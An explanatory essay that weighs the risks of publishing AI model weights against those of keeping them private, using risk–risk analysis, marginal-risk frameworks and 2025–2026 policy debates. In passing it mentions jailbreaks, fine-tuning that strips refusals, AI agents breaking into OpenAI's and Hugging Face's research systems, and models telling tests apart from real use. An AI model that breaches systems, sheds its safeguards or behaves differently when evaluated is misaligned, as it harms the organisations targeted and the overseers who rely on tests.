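# Risk–risk tradeoffs between releasing and withholding AI model weights

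## What releasing and withholding weights mean, and how risk is compared with risk

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts to make the model do its job well. A large model has many billions of them. To answer a question, a computer puts the text through a long series of calculations with those numbers. Anyone who has a copy of the weights, the code that specifies the calculations and enough hardware can run the model without going through its developer.

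A developer therefore has to decide who gets a copy of the model it has trained. If it publishes the weights, anyone can use and alter the model, including people who mean harm, and nobody can take the copies back. If it keeps them private, it can police how people use the model. But the developer may then gain more power, and many users may come to depend on it, so one fault could affect them all at once. Outsiders are also less likely to find that fault before it does harm. Either choice lowers some risks and raises others. Scholars of health and environmental regulation had a method for such choices long before large AI models existed, and most of the vocabulary below comes from them.

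### What the developer can still control

Open weights are model parameters that the developer publishes so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) likewise defines open models by whether their weights are broadly available. The developer may still keep the training data and training code secret, so many people avoid calling such models "open source".

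Withholding means keeping the weights private. The developer usually still runs the model on its own computers and lets people use it through a website or programming interface. Sometimes it gives outsiders no access, or allows limited access, such as by admitting a few vetted users first.

A developer that offers a model as a hosted service keeps control of it after launch. Every request passes through the developer's machines, so it can screen requests and answers, refuse some of them, limit each customer's usage and close the accounts of people who break its terms. If somebody finds a dangerous flaw, the developer can change the model for every user at once or switch it off. These protections are imperfect, since users find wordings that get past a model's refusals (jailbreaks) and thieves may copy the weights, but the developer can keep tightening the controls.

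A developer that releases a model's weights has nearly all of its influence before publication. It can leave hazardous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, test it and attach a licence. After that, anyone who downloads the model can skip any filter and fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. Fine-tuning can adapt the model to a new language or trade, but it can also remove the model's refusals. The developer may publish a safer version later, but the old copies keep working. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international group of experts, nobody can roll back all existing copies or ensure they all receive safety updates.

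Kapoor and colleagues trace both the benefits and the risks of open models to shared properties, including easier customisation and weaker monitoring. Because users can run an open model on their own hardware, a clinic can use one without sending patient records to anyone else, and a fraudster can use one without being observed. Researchers can also examine the model directly and find its faults, which the *International AI Safety Report* lists as an advantage.

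### Target risks and countervailing risks

The method for comparing risk with risk goes back to *Risk versus Risk* (1995), in which John Graham and Jonathan Wiener studied medicine, food, cars and pollution. Their starting point is that a measure against one danger often creates another. They call the danger that the measure is meant to reduce the target risk, and any danger that it creates or increases a countervailing risk.

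Airbags are a clear example of a risk–risk tradeoff. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, gives the official US figures ("iatrogenic" harm is harm caused by treatment). From their introduction in the 1980s to 1997, driver's-side airbags saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, or about 79 lives saved per death. Passenger-side airbags saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, or about five lives saved per death. A weaker airbag would kill fewer children but save fewer adults. A smarter airbag could kill fewer children and save more adults. Graham and Wiener call an option that lowers both the target risk and the countervailing risk "risk-superior".

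Wiener recommends maximizing the target risk removed minus the countervailing risk created, while limiting the combined burden of analysis and mistakes. He rejects two common simple rules, to do no harm at all and to ignore side effects.

When a developer withholds weights, the target risk is mainly misuse of the model. The countervailing risks are concentrated power, dependence on a few providers, shared failures and weaker outside scrutiny. Graham and Wiener's typology sorts these by whether the new harm is of the same type as the old one and whether it falls on the same people.

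| | Same type of harm | Different type of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Same people** | Risk offset | Risk substitution |
| **Different people** | Risk transfer | Risk transformation |

One measure can produce several of these at once. Esty's review, *What's the Risk in Risk?* (1996), describes the book's chapter on American fuel-economy rules. The rules made cars cheaper to run, so people drove more and used up part of the fuel saved, which is an offset. They also led manufacturers to build smaller cars, in which more people were injured or killed in crashes.

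A single decision about weights can do the same. Suppose that a developer has a model that is good at finding flaws in software, and keeps the weights private so that criminals cannot use it to break into hospitals' computers. The volunteers who maintain some of the hospitals' software cannot use the model either, so they miss a few flaws that they would otherwise have found and fixed. The result is a risk offset, in which the hospitals face more of the attacks that the developer wanted to prevent.

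The hospitals also rent access to the hosted model because they cannot run their own copy, so when the provider's service goes down, their work stops. This is risk substitution, since the same victims suffer an outage instead of a break-in. Suppose the developer then gives large hospital chains special access so that they can repair their systems. Criminals who have other tools turn to small clinics that did not get it. This is risk transfer, because the risk of attack has moved to different people. Finally, the developer holds a capability that firms and governments badly want, and it gains influence over decisions unrelated to hospitals. Citizens who never faced much danger from the break-ins lose some say in how they are governed. This is risk transformation, because both the harm and the people affected are new.

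The hospital story only illustrates the categories. Evidence is needed to establish whether any of these effects occurs, and on what scale. Wiener gives the same warning about his own examples, some of which he expects to be exaggerated.

### The net effect of withholding

With these terms the comparison fits on one line:

$$N = (T + A) - (C + F)$$

Here $N$ is the net effect of withholding. $T$ is the target risk avoided, meaning the misuse that withholding prevents. $A$ is the ancillary benefits, which are reductions in other risks that occur as a side effect. $C$ is the total of the countervailing risks, and $F$ is the forgone benefits, such as research and products that people would have built on the open model. Withholding is the better choice if $N$ is positive, and release is better if $N$ is negative. Each risk is counted as an expected harm, so a small chance of a very large harm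 can outweigh a likely but minor one.

Every term is a difference between two forecasts, one of the world in which the developer withholds the weights and one of the world in which it publishes them. For the target risk:

$$T = M_{\text{release}} - M_{\text{withhold}}$$

where $M$ is the harm from misuse in each world. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Say that misuse of AI would do 100 units of harm next year if the developer published its weights, and 80 units if it did not, because criminals would still have other models and older methods. Then $T$ is 20. With 2 units of ancillary benefits, 9 of countervailing risk and 6 of forgone benefits, withholding comes out ahead by 7. An analyst who entered all the misuse in the world as misuse prevented would get 87.

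Countervailing risks should also be measured against the alternative. Wiener gives the example of workers who clean up asbestos and toxic waste. The countervailing risk of the clean-up is the danger of that work minus the danger of the jobs they would otherwise have had.

Some benefits of an open model are easy to count twice because they are also reductions in risk, as when volunteers use the model to repair software. A regulator faces the same problem with sodium nitrite, a food preservative that can cause cancer but also protects against botulism, so banning it would bring back some botulism. In the formula, the loss of such protection is counted in $C$, and $F$ includes only the remaining benefits.

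"What would otherwise happen" also depends on who is deciding. When a single developer withholds its model, other models remain as available as before. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts open models 6 to 12 months behind the best private ones. With a gap of that size, one leading developer's decision to withhold would often delay wide access to a given level of capability by months, and both $T$ and $C$ cover only that delay. A law that stopped every developer from publishing would also remove the substitutes, so it would prevent more misuse but leave users more dependent on whoever held the private models.

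Either withholding or release can be treated as the "measure", with the other as the normal state of affairs. If release is the measure, concentrated power becomes the target risk and misuse the countervailing one. The sign of $N$ flips, but the advice stays the same. The choice of measure may still affect which harms people remember to look for.

The terms in the formula have no common unit, and there is no generally accepted exchange rate between a death in a cyberattack and a loss of democratic control. Borsuk, Felgenhauer and Wiener, in *Risk-Risk Analysis and SRM* (2026), respond to a version of this objection from the debate over reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, where critics say the method favours risks that are easy to quantify. They answer that risk–risk analysis is not a decision rule and imposes no single metric. It can include political risks that are hard to measure, and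 people can combine it with cost–benefit analysis or precautionary reasoning. This seems right, but without numerical estimates the formula is only a list of things to look for, and two careful people can fill it in and still disagree about whether the result is positive or negative.

The list also has no end, since every effect has further effects. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, suggests studying a side effect only as far as the likely improvement in the decision justifies the cost and delay. A provider's outage is one step away from the decision to withhold, while a shift of political power is several steps away. Each step adds room for error, but the more distant harm could also be the larger one.

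### Marginal risk

Writers on open models usually make the same comparison using marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already allow. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, experts broadly agreed by early 2025 that the risks of openness should be judged this way. As the report words it, publishing a model may increase or decrease a given risk.

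Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure for studying misuse. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists its six steps. The analyst specifies the threat, estimates the existing risk without open models, and examines the existing defences without them. The analyst then presents evidence of the added risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier studies of cyberattacks, bioweapons and other misuse against these steps and found the research insufficient to determine how much risk open models added. They also found that some disputes arose because authors had covered different steps and made different assumptions.

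Developers have begun to work this way. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI's researchers gave more weight than in earlier releases to how much the model would increase malicious capability beyond existing technology, because so little can be done after an open release. They compared the company's open model, gpt-oss, with three open-weight models that anyone could already download and with a "helpful-only" version of OpenAI's private model o3, which stood in for what a determined attacker might get out of a closed service.

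A model that adds little risk on the day of release can add more later. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) considers the added risk minimal if a model only repeats what is already cheap and available. But people keep fine-tuning models after release, which can further weaken their safeguards. The framework uses DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese reasoning model, to show that better reasoning makes misuse more feasible when a model remains vulnerable to jailbreaks. Tests before release have also become less reliable, because leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Estimates of added risk also depend on the baseline. Ten successive releases may each add little risk compared with the one before, even if the tenth adds a great deal compared with the world before the first.

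Most of this literature applies the marginal question to release. The formula requires applying it to withholding as well, and the six steps carry over with little change. For the hospital that depends on a hosted model, the threat is an outage that stops its work. The existing risk is the hospital's current dependence on a few software and cloud companies, and the existing defences include backup contracts and any open models it could run instead. An analyst can say how much risk this developer's decision adds only after identifying all of these. A hospital that can already choose among three comparable open models loses little when a fourth stays private.

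An analyst has to use the same baseline to assess the risks of releasing a model and the risks of withholding it. If publishing a model would add no danger because equivalent models are already widely available, that is also a reason to think that keeping it private would concentrate little power. But if withholding the model would keep a dangerous capability out of general reach, whoever keeps it will have a capability that others lack. The evidence on both kinds of risk is thin. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is unclear how much risk open models will pose compared with closed ones, and acknowledges that closed deployment of some models might concentrate large amounts of power or hinder open science.

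### The charge of one-sidedness

The best-known criticism of the method comes from the legal scholars Rascoff and Revesz in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002). They agree that regulators should consider side effects, but object that analysts looked only for harmful ones. Limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust were meant to clean the air, but they also reduced accidental deaths and suicides from exhaust fumes. Doctors first gave aspirin for pain and fever, and now also use it against heart attacks. An analyst who subtracts a measure's countervailing risks but never adds its ancillary benefits will find too many measures not worth taking. Rascoff and Revesz attribute this habit to the method's development in the United States as a tool for people who wanted less regulation.

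In 1995, Graham and Wiener predicted that side benefits would be rarer than side harms, for political reasons. They argued that organised groups press officials to move risks onto people who are not represented in the decision, while no comparable force produces accidental benefits. They also expected officials who foresee such benefits either to seek political support in return or to cut them.

Rascoff and Revesz rebutted this argument fairly thoroughly. It applies at most to risk transfer and risk transformation, the two types in which the harm falls on different people. Opposing groups usually contest a regulation, so the people supposedly absent from the decision are better represented than the argument assumes. And officials often cannot reduce a side benefit even if they want to. A strict limit on sulphur dioxide, for instance, also reduces greenhouse gases, and it is hard to see how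 an official could get the first effect without the second, or why they would try.

Wiener replied in his 2020 essay that the book had already asked for a full analysis of both countervailing harms and "co-benefits". He objects to narrow analysis, which can distort a case for or against regulation. His reply answers the charge against the method as its founders defined it, and Rascoff and Revesz themselves quote the book's mention of side benefits. He does not defend the prediction that such benefits are rare.

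An assessment of whether to release model weights therefore has to look for $A$ and include it in the formula. For example, a developer that hosts its model sees how people try to abuse it, and this knowledge might help to stop frauds that use other tools. An assessment that counted only misuse would be skewed towards withholding, while one that weighed the misuse prevented against four kinds of harm from withholding but left out $A$ would be skewed towards release, as Rascoff and Revesz describe.

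### Three positions

People who agree on all of this still estimate the risks differently, and they fall into three broad groups. Some think developers should withhold the weights of highly capable models, because they judge that this prevents a lot of misuse and that a mistaken release can't be undone. Others think open release is generally safer, because they expect withholding to prevent little misuse and to do more harm through concentration, dependence and lost scrutiny. A third group rejects any general answer and would decide model by model, based on evidence of what each release adds.

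## The case for withholding highly capable models

Most people who want developers to withhold the weights of very capable models agree that open release has done a lot of good so far. They worry about models that could help someone start a pandemic or shut down a power grid. Once such a model is public, they argue, nobody can undo the release, and a single user could cause a disaster.

### A mistake that nobody can correct

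A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it cannot take them back once they are public. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of open models. One of the two organisations behind the framework, Z.AI, is a Chinese company that publishes weights itself, so the point has support among developers of open models too.

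A developer that releases a model's weights gives up the controls of a hosted service, such as monitoring use and closing accounts, and users can remove the safeguards. The developer also has no records that could help investigators link an attack to a particular user.

Publishing a corrected version of a released model helps less than patching ordinary software. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to users' incentives. People install a security patch because it protects them, but a safety update to a model often removes something the old version could do, so anyone who wanted that ability has a reason to keep the old version. The paper gives the example of a person who makes nude art with an image generator. A criminal has a stronger reason to avoid the update.

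The developer therefore has to get the decision right before release, when it knows least about what people will do with the model. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). That month, Anthropic admitted that extensive testing had not let it confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

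Krueger's point also applies to hosted models, and Anthropic did offer Opus 4.6 to the public as a service. But a company that hosts its model can act on incomplete evidence, watch what happens and tighten its controls. Under the framework, developers of open models should therefore set stricter limits before release. This argument depends on good monitoring, because a provider that fails to notice abuse gains little from being able to stop it.

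### One user may be enough

Suppose that each person who has a model has the same tiny chance $p$ of causing a catastrophe with it, and that $n$ people have it and act independently. The chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If ten million people have a model and each has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of using it to cause serious harm, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. Nobody has a good estimate of the individual probability, and for a weak model it is zero however many people download it. But the calculation shows why people who favor withholding aren't reassured that almost all users are honest. A hosted service can reduce the number of users by turning some people away, and can lower the chance that each remaining user causes harm by refusing dangerous requests.

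The second part of the argument concerns the size of the harm. Harm from misuse is probably heavy-tailed, which means that a few enormous events account for much of the total. If so, a long run of harmless releases is weak evidence that the next one is worth the risk. Let $B$ be the benefits of releasing a model, $L$ the loss from a pandemic, and $q$ the amount by which the release raises the probability of one. Considering only these, withholding is better when

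$$qL > B$$

If releasing a model brought \$20 billion in benefits and a pandemic cost \$10 trillion (both figures are invented), release would stop being worthwhile once it raised the probability of a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. An analyst could easily miss an increase that small.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, use historical examples to illustrate the risk of rare catastrophes. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had limited expertise, yet it killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. They fear that a similar group with an AI adviser could instead make a pathogen, which would spread far beyond its first victims. The Black Death, which nobody designed, killed about half of Europe's population. They add that some leading models without safeguards already beat experts on many virology benchmarks,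 although good benchmark scores do not guarantee success in a laboratory.

The number of people who could use an open model this way depends partly on how hard it is to run. Seger and colleagues stressed that running one was cheap. They estimated that the largest Llama 2 model, which Meta released in 2023, cost between \$1.7 million and \$3.4 million to train but at most six cents to answer a 750-word prompt. The 2026 framework, however, says that running and modifying the largest current models takes substantial computing power and skill, so the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. That makes $n$ much smaller than the number of downloads, at least until the hardware gets cheaper.

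The calculation also has a weakness that better data would not remove. When $L$ is very large, the answer depends almost entirely on $q$, which is mostly guesswork. Withholding may also have a heavy tail. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a state with a monopoly on the most powerful AI might build an "unshakable totalitarian regime". An analyst who gives great weight to an unlikely pandemic has to do the same for an unlikely permanent dictatorship.

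### Weights that could help make weapons

In "Superintelligence Strategy", AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang treat advanced AI as a matter of national security. They expect the great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that aims at dominance. Such threats work on governments because they have a lot to lose. Terrorists are less predictable, so the three want states to limit what terrorists can do, as states already do by guarding enriched uranium and chemical weapon ingredients.

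Hendrycks and colleagues think it is implausible to keep model weights safe from the best state spies, and that trying would drive away the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. They aim for security that could stop a well-resourced terrorist group or an employee who wants to leak the weights on principle. They say that publishing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing it. Theft gives the model to one more government, whereas publication leaves the weights "irreversibly proliferated" and available to every terrorist group.

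They therefore propose an international agreement to ban releasing the weights of models above certain capability levels, such as that of an expert virologist. The logic seems sound for biology, where governments share an interest in keeping pathogens from terrorists. Inspectors would still need a test for whether a model has reached the threshold, and Krueger's remark suggests that passing such a test would not prove a model safe.

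### Attackers and defenders with the same model

One objection to withholding is that honest users outnumber criminals and can use the same model to defend themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this argument for technologies that mainly help defenders, and would spread those widely. They would restrict a technology that mainly helps attackers if the attacks could be catastrophic.

Some advocates of withholding models would restrict biology capabilities because a new pathogen can spread faster than researchers can develop a treatment. They would also restrict capabilities for attacking critical infrastructure. A water plant may run for years on software with known vulnerabilities because the operator can't interrupt the service, the supplier has gone out of business, or other equipment only works with the old version. They make an exception for attacks on software that gets frequent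 updates, such as the Chrome browser.

Seger and colleagues reach a similar but more tentative view using five questions from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who studied when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders:

- Would attackers or defenders have obtained the knowledge anyway?
- Can they understand and apply it?
- How many more people will work on defences after publication?
- Do good fixes exist?
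- How easily do those fixes reach everyone?

Publication usually helps defenders of ordinary software, since attackers would find many of the flaws anyway and automatic updates deliver the repairs. Seger and colleagues think it helps defenders less with AI models, because developers often can't tell where in a model a fault comes from, their repairs are partial, and old copies stay in use.

Most of these reasons concern flaws in the model itself. When someone uses a model to attack a browser, the flaw is in the browser, and its maker can patch it. So the five questions give a less clear answer for cyberattacks than for pathogens, and much depends on how quickly the owners of vulnerable systems install patches.

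### The warnings of 2026

Cyberattacks became the main test of the argument in 2026, after Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos publicly because of its hacking ability. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects predictions from April 2026. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expected attackers to gain new ways into nearly all software, and "chaos" to follow.

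OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, added a warning that summer in *The Defender's Window*. He wrote that OpenAI had begun earlier in the year to release its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, but that other companies had since published open models only a few months behind. He thought the next one was likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* dates the post to August and reports that it links to GLM-5.3, a model from Z.AI.

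In Brockman's version of the argument, withholding gives defenders a head start, which they lose when an open model catches up. He wanted companies to use their remaining time to find and repair their weaknesses, and he did not ask for a ban on open models. He thought AI might eventually favour defenders.

He was writing after AI agents broke into OpenAI's research systems and then into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident showed what such agents can do, but they ran on OpenAI's own models, with safeguards reduced for an internal test, so keeping the weights private did not prevent it.

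Lambert doubts that an open version of Mythos would have been a disaster. He considers GLM-5.3 about as capable, and more than a month after its release he saw little public evidence of serious harm. He became less sure in late October, when companies disclosed a series of critical flaws in widely used software, and he conceded that "fine" may have been the wrong word for what was coming. The early evidence supports a forecast of expensive disruption better than one of disaster. It has little bearing on biology, where the argument for withholding rests on a rare event that a few months without an incident cannot rule out.

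### Other ways to get the benefits

Many more people would accept the risks of releasing model weights if withholding them meant losing all the benefits of open models. Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that society could get much of those benefits by other means. At the time, Meta had just released Llama 2, while OpenAI offered GPT-4 only as a service.

To support outside testing, they suggested that developers give independent auditors deeper access, pay the public to report faults, and release models in stages. They also suggested letting researchers who needed the weights download them under an agreement, after an identity check, and letting other companies build products on a hosted model through add-ons reviewed before launch. They pointed out that people can benefit from a system without operating it. For example, if a drug-discovery model could also design poisons, a controlled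 laboratory could run it and everyone could still have the medicines.

Seger and colleagues admit that these substitutes would not make up for every loss. They suggest that an independent body decide who gets access, because a developer might favour friendly researchers or limit which questions they can study. This part of the case depends on companies or governments providing the substitutes, so it does not support a developer that withholds its weights and offers none.

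### How far the case reaches

Hardly anyone who argues for withholding weights wants all of them withheld. Seger and colleagues say that some highly capable models will be too risky to publish "at least initially". They say they are not calling existing models too dangerous or predicting how dangerous the next generation will be, and they expect some withheld models to become safe to publish as defences improve. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise see restriction as a way to give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

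OpenAI has published model weights, and in its cybersecurity action plan it rejects both unrestricted release and limiting the strongest cyber tools to a few selected organisations. Even some people with extreme fears about AI accept open weights. In the LessWrong post *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) wants to stop the development of the most advanced AI altogether but sees no need to ban open models. danielms discloses working for a company that serves open models.

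Seger and colleagues chose "highly capable" over "frontier" because the frontier moves, and a model that can help make a weapon remains dangerous after better models overtake it. The case for withholding will therefore cover more models as the technology improves. Today it might apply to a handful of companies. In a few years many developers could be able to train a model above the same capability threshold, and all of them would have to withhold unless defences had improved enough to raise it. Voluntary restraint by one company would then achieve little, which explains why Hendrycks and colleagues want an agreement between states.

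### The charge that withholding concentrates power

Critics object that withholding weights would leave a few companies in control of a dangerous technology. Seger and colleagues answer that releasing weights spreads power less than people assume. Training a leading model takes money, chips and staff that few organisations have. The company that releases a model can also build volunteers' improvements into its own products and hire people who already know its tools. Open release lets more people adapt a model, but it gives the general public very little say over which models companies build or what rules they follow.

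They would rather give the public that say directly. They suggest measures such as citizens' assemblies, elected oversight boards, and a trust, controlled by a representative sample of the public, that would hold a "golden share" able to outvote all other shareholders. They also want governments to regulate the companies and consider taxing and redistributing the profits.

Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a single state-led project to build superintelligence, because rivals would try to sabotage it and the winner could dominate everyone else. They also propose that companies offering AI models check the identity of customers who want access to hazardous capabilities, so that a virologist could get help that an anonymous user could not. Governments would test the safeguards, and the law would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause great harm.

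In October 2026, OpenAI proposed similar oversight in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It wants common rules on transparency and accountability, public bodies able to test models before companies deploy them, and security requirements for developers and for firms that host models. OpenAI sells access to private models, so it has an interest in rules that leave its business intact.

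These proposals address some kinds of power better than others. Testing and liability can make a company more careful with a dangerous model, but a hospital still can't run its own copy, and the company can still raise prices or cut a customer off. Strong regulation also moves some of the power to the government. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that companies may capture their regulators, and propose involving open-source developers, academics and civil society in writing the rules. That might work in a democracy with a capable regulator, but it offers much less protection if the government wants to use the models against its opponents.

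## The case that open release is the safer course

Most people who think open release is safer accept that criminals can misuse an open model and that nobody can recall it, but they expect greater harm if only a few companies hold capable models. Their best-known statement is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter to American policymakers that Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other companies and organisations published on 24 July 2026.

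### A letter against a ban

A week earlier, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. The launch rattled investors and led policymakers in Washington to talk of a crackdown on Chinese AI, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026). The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* adds that Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of training Kimi on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable 5, a practice called distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* reports that almost 200 companies, most of them start-ups, asked President Trump not to cut off Chinese open models.

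The July letter mentioned neither China nor Moonshot. Its signatories asked officials to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and defended distillation as a common technique, but accepted targeted rules against unlawful copying. In September the chief technology officer of Mozilla, a signatory, wrote in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

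The letter is mainly about what the law should allow. It does not commit signatories to publishing anything, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it by saying that the world needs both closed and open frontier models.

### The letter's safety argument

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", such as the difficulty of tracing modified versions. They still think a ban would be wrong, partly because closed models are less safe than they look. Attackers can breach them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

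The argument for open release is strongest in the case of theft. If a hostile government copies the weights of a private model that is good at breaking into computers, it can attack hospitals that have never been able to test their own systems against that model. The developer may not even know about the theft. Even Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that companies can prevent such thefts, though they add that publication spreads a model much further. The signatories' statement that "relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe" is consistent with that point, because it is true even if closed models are usually safer.

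The letter's signatories also argue that if a country depends on a few closed models, each is a single point of failure, and a breach or breakdown in one can harm everyone who uses it. Open models give users alternatives. They also let many researchers look for flaws and build safeguards. The signatories compare this to open-source software, which they think has shown that transparency can be more secure than secrecy. Seger and colleagues' objection applies here, since people who find a flaw in a model often cannot fully repair it or replace the old copies.

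The signatories' third point is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Nvidia made this case at greater length three days later in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, when it launched a group of companies that develop open security tools. The company argues that defenders must be able to inspect a model, adapt it and run it on their own machines, and cites Hugging Face, whose staff turned to an open model after closed ones refused to help them analyse a break-in.

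A developer could instead let trusted defenders use a hosted model without releasing the weights. Nvidia would answer that defenders often hold data they can't send to an outside company, need to tailor the model to their own systems, and should not all depend on one supplier. These are real advantages of open weights, but they are smaller than the benefit of having a capable model at all, which hosted access also provides.

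Whether release reduces attacks depends partly on how much hosted access already helps defenders. In a hypothetical case, publishing a model lets criminals carry out 30 more successful attacks a year and lets defenders stop 40 others. If defenders would otherwise have no such model, release prevents 10 attacks a year on balance. But if hosted access would already let them stop 25 of those 40, release stops only 15 more and still adds 30, so the total rises by 15. The argument that release helps defenders is therefore strongest for people whom no provider would approve, such as a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software in a country that the provider does not serve.

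The signatories estimate neither number, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that broad access seemed at least as likely to favour attackers. An experiment by the research group Epoch AI shows why the question is hard. Epoch used the open model GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. Lambert, whose publication Interconnects AI signed the letter, points out that a criminal would still have to put such a site where people would find it. The open model let outside researchers discover the danger, but it was also available to criminals.

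Nvidia opposes "blanket restrictions" on open models, but it wants strong safeguards, rigorous testing, quick repairs and clear rules against malicious use. Many people who would withhold only a few very dangerous models could agree with this position.

### Renting from a few firms

In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), Ben Brooks, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center who used to lead public policy at the image-model company Stability AI, worried that the same outcome could come about less visibly. He noted that American companies were starting to publish their weaker models and keep their best ones private. OpenAI had released gpt-oss two days before the more capable, closed GPT-5. Meta had delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models behind paywalls.

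If that became normal, Brooks argued, everyone else would depend on a few firms for the most capable AI. He called this "digital feudalism", in which small businesses and public agencies have to automate their work but "must rent their digital plows from a handful of companies". This dependence affects safety, because customers cannot examine a model for hidden faults before using it, cannot retrain it for a local language or a medical specialty, and have to trust the provider's promises about privacy. Many people were adapting open models by August 2025, when developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama.

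Brooks thinks precautionary laws could bring this about without banning anything. Suppose a state makes developers liable for harm done with any model above a certain training cost. A company that hosts its model can comply by monitoring customers and closing accounts. A company that publishes its weights can do neither, and it cannot tell in advance what a court would consider reasonable care. The same rule therefore gives the second company a good reason to stop publishing.

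He accepts that open models are easier to misuse, other things being equal, and that the controls OpenAI and Anthropic keep over their models measurably lower risk. But he argues that developers are only one line of defence. Banks can block suspicious payments, social media companies can remove fraudulent posts, and firms that sell fertiliser or synthetic DNA can control who buys the ingredients of a weapon. He would permit powerful open models by default but accept a requirement that developers have outsiders test them before release.

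Brooks also relied on the judgement that even the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages". That judgement is now outdated, since within a year Anthropic was withholding Claude Mythos because of its hacking ability. His worry about dependence still stands, but his conclusion that the harm of precaution outweighs the danger now requires a new estimate of the danger.

The gap between open and closed models also affects how serious the dependence is. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open models took about four months to match the length of task that closed ones could handle. With a lag that short, people have to rent only the newest abilities, and only for a few months. But the lag is short because some companies, many of them Chinese, keep publishing strong models. Brooks himself doubts that they always will, since training costs are enormous and only firms with other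 lucrative businesses may be able to give the models away.

### Resilience

Another argument for openness is based on the expectation that restrictions will eventually fail. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should concentrate on resilience, a society's ability to keep working through a shock. They reject "nonproliferation", meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, such as a ban on open weights.

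Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that the cost keeps falling. A government that wanted to keep a capability rare would therefore have to watch a growing number of people more and more closely. If it relied on that effort, a single leak could leave it with few other defences. They would rather put defences where an attack does its damage. Controls on dangerous biological materials, for instance, hinder a terrorist whether the instructions came from an AI model or a library.

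They expect most of the measures they recommend, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, to help however AI develops. They put open releases in a separate group of measures that would help if AI turns out to be a powerful but ordinary technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to pursue these measures "cautiously" and be ready to change course. A reader who thinks superintelligence is likely could accept their reasoning and still want weights withheld.

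In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research organisation. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and give this as a reason to work on defences other than aligning models and limiting their spread. This forecast does not imply that developers should publish more weights.

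People who favour withholding weights also want resilience, and some would withhold them partly to gain time to build it. Resilience is therefore an argument for release only if restrictions weaken it. Narayanan and Kapoor think they do, by drawing attention away from other defences and leaving safety research to the staff of a few companies. The claim about attention is plausible, since a minister who believes that a ban works has less reason to pay for safer water plants. But they also note the long-standing complaint that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics. This neglect began well before anyone proposed restricting AI, so publishing weights might not end it.

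### Leaving the field to others

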